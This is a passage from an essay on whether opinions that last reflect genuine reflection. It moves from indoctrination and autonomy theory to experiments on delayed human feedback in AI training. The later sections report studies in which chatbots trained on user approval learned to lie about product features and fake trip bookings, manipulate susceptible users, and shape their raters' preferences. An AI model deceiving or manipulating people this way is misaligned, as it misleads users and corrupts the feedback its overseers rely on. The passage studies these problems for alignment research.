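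The surveys still don't show how any individual arrived at his answer. Some respondents may have abandoned the belief after the war and taken it up again for other reasons. This is very unlikely to explain the whole difference between the generations, so the sufficiency claim is almost certainly false.

### Why indoctrinated beliefs are stable

Two former members of a sect might both still believe, ten years after leaving, that its founder foresaw a drought. Suppose they then learn that he wrote the prediction after the drought had begun. One checks the date and gives up the belief, while the other decides that the document is a test of her faith. A follow-up survey taken before they learned this would have recorded the same persistence in both.

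The second woman's belief is stable because she can't treat evidence against it as evidence, which is also what is wrong with how she holds it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is steady and useless for the same reason. Indoctrination makes a belief last by damaging the person's ability to revise it, so the belief's stability can't count in its favour.

Ranalli's *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) helps to explain how the damage can outlast the group. He argues that indoctrination works through "epistemically insulating content", meaning a belief that comes with the rule that it is wrong to take the alternatives seriously. If a recruit learns that the founder is always right and that only traitors question him, she takes the second lesson with her when she leaves, so no one has to keep her from questioning him. On this account indoctrination need not bypass reason, so it could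 cover a prisoner who argued his way to a conclusion and then learned never to reopen it.

How persistence counts as evidence depends on what the person has heard since forming the opinion. We would expect a considered opinion to stay much the same if she has heard nothing new about the question, but we would expect someone who can still revise her opinion to become less sure after hearing strong reasons against it. If her opinion stays unchanged after she hears such reasons, that is some evidence that she can't revise it, and the evidence is stronger the better the reasons are.

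A critic could abuse this principle by treating everyone who disagrees with him as closed-minded. The sect member, for example, may have found out that the document was a forgery. The critic should judge her by how she deals with the objection, not just by whether she gives in to it. Whether an indoctrinated person could still pass a test of further reflection is a separate question.

### Autonomy and personal history

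Some philosophers hold that people are autonomous as long as they currently endorse their desires and values, and these fit together. A successfully indoctrinated person may meet this standard, since she is sincere, consistent and glad to be the way she is. *History-based* accounts of autonomy therefore add that how a person acquired her desires and values matters.

John Christman set out one such account in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He was writing about desires, but his conditions can be extended to beliefs. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

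1. she did not resist the process by which it developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
3. her self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

A prisoner in Peking who comes to accept his guilt may not resist the process, and may later be grateful for it. But hunger, exhaustion and isolation inhibit self-reflection, and if they explain why he accepted his guilt, he fails the second condition.

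In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann is devoted to her work because of choices she has made over many years. Beth works less hard, until her dean secretly has her brainwashed so that her values match Ann's. Beth is now like Ann in every respect that matters to their work, and is just as content with her values. Mele argues that Beth still doesn't hold them autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and left her unable, in practice, to shed them.

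Waiting longer would not help a researcher tell Ann and Beth apart, because both would give the same answers even if she surveyed them for twenty years. She would need to know what happened to Beth.

The two accounts can disagree, however. Coercive persuasion worked largely through the prisoner's own reasoning, so it less obviously bypassed his capacities in Mele's sense, although Christman's second condition clearly applies. The accounts also concern desires and values in general, and a factual belief can go wrong in ways they don't cover. For example, a woman may freely choose to read only one newspaper and become badly misinformed.

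### Everyone has an upbringing

People don't choose their first values. Parents teach children to tell the truth, share their toys and fear traffic long before the children can judge the reasons. If beliefs acquired this way are not autonomous, it seems that no beliefs are, because people judge everything they learn later by what they learned as children. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, raises the possibility that some indoctrination is necessary, unavoidable or even good.

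On Mele's account, ordinary upbringing bypasses little because a small child has hardly any capacity for controlling her own mental life. But the same reasoning would excuse indoctrination. A six-year-old in a Nazi school had no more of this capacity than any other six-year-old, and we would hardly want to say that her teachers did nothing to her autonomy.

Christman's account does better because it lets a person assess the process later. An adult can ask whether she would have resisted the way her parents taught her to be honest if she had understood what they were doing. She can reasonably answer no, since honesty has served her well and they let her argue about it when she was older. It is much harder to imagine someone calmly approving of a process that taught her to hate her neighbours and regard every doubt as treason.

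Her parents helped to form the mind she is answering with, but that isn't a problem if she can question one part of what she learned while relying on the rest, and then question another part. Good parents make this easier over time by giving reasons and accepting disagreement, while indoctrinators make it harder. The difference is one of degree, and many families and schools fall somewhere in between.

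Some people indoctrinated as children later become able to judge what they were taught. Voigtländer and Voth quote the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth. He recalled that at five and six he and other children swallowed nationalist lessons "as naturally as our morning milk". He could not have judged those lessons then, but decades later he described them as indoctrination and wrote that children like him had never had a chance unless their parents resisted.

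## Lasting over time compared with surviving further reflection

A follow-up survey measures whether an opinion persists, not whether the person would keep it after more information, better arguments and more thought. Many philosophers think this second property, stability under further reflection, is a better test.

A person's change of opinion persists if she still holds the new opinion later, which a researcher can check by asking her again. It is stable if she would still hold that opinion after reflecting further, and this can be true even if she never does. Time matters to both, but persistence only requires it to pass, so two months in which she never thinks about the question count fully towards persistence and not at all towards stability.

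All four combinations are possible:

| | Would survive further reflection | Would not survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts | A tenant turns down a cheaper flat because of the train fare | A sect member believes for thirty years that the founder foretold a drought |
| Fades | A man solves a puzzle about a game show and forgets the solution | A shopper believes a charming salesman until the next morning |

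A tenant turned down a flat that would have saved her £100 a month in rent but added £140 a month to her train fares. A year later she still thinks she chose well, and checking the figures would confirm it.

In the puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. The man picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers him the chance to switch. His first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, so switching has a 2/3 chance of winning. The man follows and accepts this argument. Two months later he says that switching makes no difference, but he would change his answer again if someone took him through the argument.

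The salesman offered a phone for £30 a month over two years, or £720. Buying the same phone for £400 and paying £10 a month for calls would cost £640. The shopper lost interest before doing this sum, but the sum would also have changed his mind.

The sect member never wavers in her belief, even though the founder wrote his prediction of the drought after it had begun. Whether further reflection would lead her to give up the belief depends on whether she would still see every doubt as a betrayal while reflecting. This is a serious problem for using stability as a criterion.

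Neither lasting over time nor surviving further reflection shows how an opinion was formed. A man who accepts vaccination because he likes the doctor's voice has weighed no reasons, but his opinion might survive further reading. A juror who convicts someone on forged evidence may have weighed the evidence carefully, and would still change her mind on learning of the forgery. Stability is therefore most useful for deciding whether to rely on an opinion. To find out whether a conversation made someone reflect, a researcher also needs evidence of how that person considered the reasons they heard.

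### What the philosophers idealize

John Rawls wanted moral theory to start from *considered judgments*, the ones people make when they are likely to judge well. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), he gave duration a small role by requiring evidence that competent judges had reached the same judgment about similar cases at other times and places. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while frightened, or when they stand to gain. People then compare the remaining judgments with general principles and revise either until they fit together, which Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. For example, a woman might believe that people deserve whatever they can earn, and also that nobody deserves to be poor because of an illness they were born with. She would have to qualify one of these beliefs. Rawls did not expect the equilibrium to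 be permanent, since a new case might upset it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts without anyone telling her what to value. Suppose a man has avoided dogs for forty years because one bit him as a child. If his aversion would disappear once he fully absorbed how rarely dogs bite, it is irrational on Brandt's account, however long he has had it. The procedure takes time only because people can need time to absorb facts.

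Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. Railton says a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Even if the craving for milk lasted all week, milk would still be bad for him.

David Lewis argued in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that to value something is to want to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. An addict may desire a drug every day for years without wanting to have that desire, so even a very persistent desire may not be evidence of what he values.

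Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies similar ideas to what a very powerful AI should aim for. He proposed that the AI act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as those wishes would agree. For example, a man who asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks it contains a diamond would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky borrows Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium" and describes the task as combining "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species".

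These philosophers care little about how long an opinion lasts because they want to correct mistakes, and a mistake can last until someone corrects it. Most of them were writing about values. On a factual question, such as whether a driving charge reduces pollution, surviving reflection does not make an opinion true, although it may be good evidence that the opinion is true.

### Reflection may lead to more than one place

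The order in which someone hears arguments may affect her final opinion. It did in the health insurance experiment by Druckman and colleagues, perhaps because people had forgotten the earlier articles. An idealized reader would forget nothing, but order could still affect her opinion because one argument can change how a person judges the next.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now thinks the novel would brainwash her, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. She might also judge a book about famine relief quite differently if she read the novel first.

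A defender of the criterion can treat stability as a matter of degree. Five arguments can come in 120 orders. If an opinion would survive 114 of them, or 95%, its dependence on order is a minor worry. If it would survive only 60, further reflection doesn't settle the question, and calling either answer the person's considered opinion would be misleading. Researchers can't test every order on one person, but they can randomly assign different orders to different people and compare the results.

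### The idealized person may be a stranger

Full information would change a person a great deal. David Sobel (1994) pointed out that she would have to know what very different lives are like from the inside, and that some of those lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers life in a large city can't fully experience what it is like to have known only a small religious community. Living each life in turn doesn't solve the problem, because each life would affect how she experienced the next. Connie Rosati (1995) argued that someone who had been through all this might have a different personality, and asked why her preferences should have authority over the person she used to be.

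*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a modern computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Knowledge may create new interests as well as show people how to pursue their old ones.

Carlsmith takes the worry further by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand, and says creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies, but he can't tell whether his idealized self has discovered something precious or become alien to him.

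Railton's answer is to treat the idealized person as an adviser, who says what she would want for the actual person in his circumstances. This avoids giving Lonnie the tastes of someone who knows everything, but he still needs a reason to trust the adviser's values. Another option is to idealize less. A woman who spends a weekend reading about driving charges is recognisably the same person afterwards, and she can understand why she changed her mind. This lower standard is probably enough for research on opinion change, although she may miss an argument that takes a year to appreciate.

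### Passing the test from inside

Suppose the sect member gets all the information, arguments and time she wants. She reads the evidence about the founder's prediction, concludes that enemies forged it, and keeps her belief. Brandt accepted a similar consequence of his own theory, that a desire counts as rational if its roots in childhood are so deep that no amount of vivid information would remove it.

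One could require the sect member to reflect without the rule that doubt is betrayal, but then someone has to decide which of her rules to remove. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealization procedure. It could be the same for everyone, depend on the person's actual attitudes, or depend on her idealized attitudes. If it depended on the sect member's actual attitudes, the rule would stay. Using her idealized attitudes is circular, because finding out what they are already requires an idealization procedure. A procedure that is the same for everyone avoids both problems, but its designers need to justify it to people who reject it.

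Philosophers and researchers can make the test harder to pass in three ways, none of which completely solves the problem.

Researchers can present the same arguments to people who begin as believers, opponents and newcomers. If they all reach the same opinion, it is unlikely to depend on something they heard earlier, such as a sermon. This test works well for factual questions and many questions of policy, but it is too strict for personal attachments. As Carlsmith notes, people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and this hardly makes their affection a mistake.

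Researchers can also present a believer with the strongest opposing case, since weak objections don't test a belief very much. To check whether she is judging an objection or only the person who makes it, they could randomly attribute it to a fellow member or to an outsider. If the objection is a date that anyone can look up, she should respond in much the same way whoever it is attributed to.

Finally, they can add a condition on how the opinion arose, as the history-based accounts of autonomy do. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and who would reject the feeling if she knew this. Telling people how they came to an opinion is therefore part of giving them more information. But an indoctrinated person may learn how she came to her beliefs and still approve of that process.

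### Asking people to reconsider

Economists have begun to measure a small part of what these theories describe. They show people where their choices conflict and let them reconsider.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement. The same gamble appeared in different forms, such as a single 25% chance of a prize and a 50% chance of reaching a second gamble with a 50% chance of that prize. When students chose differently in the two forms, the researchers showed them both choices and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. Students could change either choice, both or neither. The researchers assumed that the revised choices would be closer to what the students would want under ideal conditions, and cited Railton among others.

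The detailed results cover 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised conflicting choices towards consistency 46% of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions about choices that already agreed, students changed them only 1.9% of the time, so the question alone did not make people change their answers. By the end of the second session, the share of possible conflicts that occurred had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. One kind of conflict did not become rarer: some students still chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and they may have thought that this mattered.

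The second session also shows how an improvement can fade and return. The researchers counted circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These were the average numbers per student:

| | Before reconsidering | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second session, 2–4 weeks later | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only about 30% of the improvement (0.3 out of 1.0) remained when the students came back, but most of it returned when they reconsidered, as with the man who forgot the solution to the game-show puzzle. However, the students removed circular preferences by ranking the options, and any ranking does this, even a careless one. The table therefore shows that they were willing to be consistent, but it doesn't show that they returned to the same preferences.

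Comparing the choices themselves gives better evidence. Students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72.2%. Reconsidering therefore seems to have made choices slightly more repeatable, which gives the evidential claim some support. But the difference is only about four percentage points, so a researcher who knew only that a choice had lasted would learn very little about whether the student had reconsidered it.

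The students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Benjamin and colleagues regret using the word "but" when telling students that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another, because it hints at an error. They suggest that future experiments also ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers let people have a rule used to choose between real gambles for them. About 85% accepted each sensible rule, while about 10% accepted its opposite. But people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

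The researchers then showed participants 468 cases in which their choices broke a sensible rule they had accepted. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices to fit in only 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. This suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes by participants' own standards.

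The pattern is weaker than these totals suggest. An online version with 500 people tested a sensible rule about combining gambles. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to follow the rule as to drop it (36% against 17%), while higher scorers were about equally likely to do either. Some participants may have deferred to the rule without thinking much about it.

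Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and found clear evidence of this kind of correction for only two of the six rules. They then tested one of these two rules on 451 new participants. Under this rule, adding a third option should not reverse a choice between the first two. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. Yet 51% had accepted the opposite rule at the start, which suggests that many had not understood it.

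In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Bayle and colleagues suspect that people fail to recognise mistakes when a rule is complicated. If so, a choice that survives a chance to reconsider may still be a mistake. They also describe experiments that offer this chance as involving some "education" or "preaching", so people may revise a choice that was not a mistake.

### A challenge test

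Participants in these experiments are asked to make their choices consistent, but people can be consistent and still badly informed. A *challenge test* would instead present the arguments for both sides at the follow-up. An early experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974), which Benjamin and colleagues review, used part of this design. Participants read an argument for each of two opposing choices before deciding, and rated how convincing the arguments were.

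For the chatbot conversation about the driving charge, the test could work as follows:

1. Two months after the conversation, researchers give a briefing to a random half of each group.
2. The briefing contains the strongest case for the charge and the strongest case against it, written by people who believe them. Half of the readers see each case first.
3. Readers restate both cases in their own words, and the researchers correct any misunderstandings.
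4. Everyone then says what they think of the charge. People without a briefing provide the ordinary measure of persistence.

The treatment effect can disappear for opposite reasons, so the results need careful interpretation. Suppose average support right after the conversation was 62 in the treated group and 51 in the control group, as in the first invented example. The table gives the ordinary result at the follow-up and three possible results after the briefing.

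| Result at the follow-up | Treated | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 57 | 52 | 5 |
| Briefing supports the new opinion | 62 | 61 | 1 |
| Briefing undoes the new opinion | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Groups stay apart after the briefing | 62 | 52 | 10 |

If the briefing supports the new opinion, the control group, which never spoke to the chatbot, reaches the same view after considering both sides, so the opinion seems stable under further reflection. If the briefing reverses the new opinion, the treated group returns to about where it would have been without the conversation. The difference between the groups is only 1 point in both cases, so researchers also have to look at each group's opinions.

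The effect is largest when the groups stay apart, at 0.91 times the immediate effect of 11 points. But here people have considered the same arguments and still disagree depending on whether they talked to a chatbot. The conversation may have given the treated group a good reason that the briefing left out, or it may have made them less willing to take the case against the charge seriously. Researchers could test which explanation is right by adding the chatbot's main arguments to the briefing. If the control group then moved up to 62, the missing reason would explain the gap.

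Adding a third group, whom the chatbot had persuaded to oppose the charge, would strengthen the test. If all three groups ended near 61, the result would hardly depend on where people had started. The researchers could also tell a random half of each briefed group that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade people. If this lowered support only in the treated groups that had moved towards the charge, some of their support had probably come from trust in the chatbot.

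Even a good result would not show how people had originally changed their minds. If the charge was a good idea, a chatbot that flattered people into supporting it would produce the same figures as one that reasoned with them. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence from the first conversation, such as whether weaker arguments persuaded people less. The briefing is also much shorter than the reflection Railton or Lewis meant. An opinion that survives half an hour with the best arguments on both sides might not survive a year of study, but an ordinary follow-up does not test it against those arguments at all.

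## Follow-up measurement in human feedback for AI systems

Developers of AI systems depend on human judgments, but they rarely ask anyone to judge the same answer twice. The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as typically crowdsourced workers.
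2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices.
3. The developer trains the system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In a common version, the difference between two scores matches the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

r(A) − r(B) = ln [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)]

If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B. Training then pushes the system towards answers like A. But if only half of the same raters still preferred A two weeks later, the difference based on their later preferences would be zero, and training on those preferences would not favour A.

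### What a second judgment adds

Raters usually choose within minutes, before anyone has acted on the answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises evidence that they favour long answers and answers that agree with the user, and that they overestimate how factual assertive answers are. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

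Asking raters to repeat a comparison can show which of their choices were little better than guesses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. Their choices were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first found one answer only slightly better that the researchers did not use such judgments to test models.

People can be inconsistent even when they answer carefully. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in up to five sessions over two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a case 6% to 20% of the time. Each case also appeared twice within a session, so some of this inconsistency can't be moral change over time. But people were less consistent when cases were difficult and when they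 considered more of the patients' characteristics, and somewhat less consistent when they took longer to decide.

This complicates a proposal to rely on stable raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. If the kidney results apply there too, some of those raters may have been inconsistent because they took more into account.

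### Judging with hindsight

A second judgment is most useful when the rater has learned something in the meantime. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown what happened when the customer followed the advice. A language model played the customers and raters during training. The first chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a feature they lacked, while the second said that none of them had it.

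Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was calculated from these choices.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
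| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings did not reveal which chatbot was misleading and which was honest. But the second rating came in the same session, so people changed their minds because of new information rather than the passage of time. The method also relies on a simulation that has no access to the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the outcome. The method suits purchases better than values, because a customer can discover that her television lacks a feature, but receiving a product won't show her whether honesty matters more than kindness.

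*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings from everyday life. A browser extension prompted eight people to rate chatbot answers immediately, and again when a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. Trust changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it had been repealed.

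The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the changes in the other four reported measures were not. Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. The repeated questions also made one participant more suspicious of flattering answers, so the ratings may partly reflect the study itself. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one should have seen something coming.

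In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated their conversations with chatbots over a month. At first they found chatbots that sought a personal relationship especially appealing, but the appeal declined with continued use. The study concludes that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate long-term approval of such behaviour.

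### When the system influences the judge

A person's later approval of an AI system can also result from the system's influence on her. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for later emotional conversations.

Two years earlier, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, had analysed this problem with an imaginary user called Bob. An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before it does so, he would score this at −100. Afterwards, he scores it at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. The AI's best policy depends on which of Bob's opinions counts:

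- If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, showing him three theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him pays.
- If only his final opinion counts, one theory is enough to score 100, because the Bob who objected no longer has a say.
- If only his initial opinion counts, the AI leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one even if he later wanted to stop.

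Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to the second case, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Waiting two weeks doesn't solve this, since Bob will still approve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes the condition that people should endorse what happened, judging by their final preferences, which Bob would also do.

Waiting longer to collect feedback can even strengthen a system's incentive to influence people. If training takes later rewards into account, the system can learn slower forms of influence and has more time to benefit from them. But waiting can also reveal influence that backfires, such as clickbait that gets clicks at first but later loses the user's trust. Delayed feedback therefore helps when people come to regret the influence, but not when the influence also keeps them from regretting it.

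Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. One of them requires the AI to let a person's preferences develop as they would have without it. This protects the person from undesirable influence, but it would also forbid a tutor from helping a student develop better preferences than she would have on her own.

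### Rewarding opinions that last

Suppose a developer tries to encourage reflection by rewarding a system for opinions that last. The reward could undermine itself as follows:

1. The system earns a reward if a person still holds the opinion two months after their conversation.
2. It tries different ways of talking, and training strengthens whatever tends to come before lasting opinions.
3. Good reasons may make an opinion last. So may getting the person to announce it to her friends, teaching her to distrust critics, or repeating the message every week.
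4. The reward is the same in every case, so training favours whatever works most reliably.
5. Unreflective changes begin to last as often as reflective ones.
6. Lasting then no longer makes it more probable that a change was reflective.

These invented figures for 1,000 changes of opinion start from the earlier likelihood-ratio example:

| | Before the reward | After training on it |
|---|---|---|
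| Reflective changes | 300 | 100 |
| Reflective changes that last | 150 | 60 |
| Other changes | 700 | 900 |
| Other changes that last | 175 | 540 |
| Reflective share of lasting changes | 46% | 10% |

The total number of lasting changes would rise from 325 to 600, while the number of lasting reflective changes would fall from 150 to 60. The developer would see the total rise and might think the system had become better at making people reflect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

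Experiments have shown that models trained on users' immediate approval can learn to manipulate them, but have not yet shown this for models trained on lasting opinion change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that it had booked their trip when its booking tool had failed. As a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use in users who would approve. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else.

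Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant no longer learned to lie, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. A delayed rating would probably reveal the lie, because by then the user would have found that she had no ticket. It might not reveal the persuasion, since a user who had decided against the trip might never learn that the booking had failed.

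The researchers deliberately made the simulated users easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. They also found no significant increase in harm when they trained over up to ten steps of conversation instead of one or two, though they attributed this to unstable training.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reported that rewarding models only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. The reward favoured larger changes regardless of how the model achieved them. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for the model's conduct could make it both better behaved and more persuasive. A reward for lasting opinions would need similar safeguards, because it too depends only on the result.

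### A protocol with three measurements

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to correct the spelling in her novel, and the novel is bad. Raters judge whether the assistant should tell her so, on a scale from 0 (only correct the spelling) to 100 (tell her the novel is bad). A developer wants to know whether the raters' opinions are still worth using after they have discussed the question with a model.

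The developer randomly assigns half the raters to a model that argues for telling her and the other half to a conversation about pets. Everyone answers right after the conversation and again two weeks later. They then read the strongest case for keeping to the spelling and answer a third time.

Raters should not see their earlier answers when they are asked again. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences, much like the people whose answers had been altered on a tablet. Asking raters to confirm an old choice would therefore give little evidence that their opinion had persisted.

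Both groups start at an average of 50. The table shows the control group's later averages and three possible results for the treated group, with the difference from the control group in brackets. All figures are invented.

| Group | Right after | Two weeks later | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Treated: opinion fades | 62 (+12) | 52 (+2) | 43 (+1) |
| Treated: opinion lasts but gives way | 62 (+12) | 60 (+10) | 43 (+1) |
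| Treated: opinion lasts and holds | 62 (+12) | 60 (+10) | 51 (+9) |

If the opinion fades, the developer should not treat the raters' first answers as their settled view. But the raters may still have reflected, since people can forget good arguments. A reminder at the follow-up might restore the opinion.

If the opinion change lasts but weakens when raters read the opposing argument, the persistence ratio after two weeks is high, at 10/12, or 0.83. The opposing argument then lowers the treated group's answers by 17 points and the control group's by only 8. The change's persistence depended on raters not having heard the other side, so the developer should not train on the two-week answers. The result also doesn't establish whether the raters reflected, because they may have recognised a better argument or may agree with whatever they read last.

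If the opinion lasts and holds up under the challenge, the treated raters end at 51, almost where they began. The challenge lowered both groups' answers by similar amounts, and the model's argument still accounts for a 9-point difference between them. Without a control group, the developer might think the conversation had no remaining effect. Of the three results, this one is the best evidence of reflection, though loyalty to the model could also explain it.

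The result would be more worrying if the treated raters stayed at 60 after the challenge, which would widen their difference from the control group to 18 points. As in the earlier challenge test, they might have a good answer to the challenge or might have stopped taking objections seriously. A system rewarded for durable opinions could learn to cause either, so the developer would have to read the conversations to find out which had happened.

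### The case against delayed judgments

One objection is that waiting may add nothing. After two weeks, a rater who relies on her memory of an answer knows less about it than she did at first, and if she rereads it, she makes another quick judgment. Unless she has learned something in between, there is little reason to prefer her later judgment.

Developers can often check an answer's claims, show raters its likely consequences, and give them the best case for the other side immediately. In Liang and colleagues' study, the second ratings were much more informative than the first, even though there was no real delay between them. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends, among other things, asking raters to state their criteria before they choose.

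Follow-up measurement is also expensive because many people don't return. In the kidney study, only 404 (33%) of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks gave valid answers in at least three sessions. If each judgment costs $1 and a third of raters return, a developer who wants 1,000 pairs of judgments has to buy 3,000 first judgments and 1,000 second ones, for $4,000. The same money would buy 4,000 single judgments. The people who return may also differ from those who don't. Tracking what users do after a conversation also intrudes on their privacy. The browser extension needed access to people's email and still obtained second ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations.

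The three-measurement protocol is also limited because it produces group averages, while a reward model learns from particular choices. A developer can't use the averages to decide which of a rater's answers to use.

These objections are strong reasons not to collect delayed judgments for every answer, and the incentive to manipulate is a strong reason not to use those judgments as a reward. The objections are weaker against occasional checks. Nobody can tell in one sitting how a companion chatbot will seem after a month, so a developer has to ask some users later. Keeping the results out of the reward limits the risk of manipulation but doesn't remove it, because a developer who trains ten versions of a system and releases the one whose users' opinions last longest is still selecting for whatever makes opinions last.
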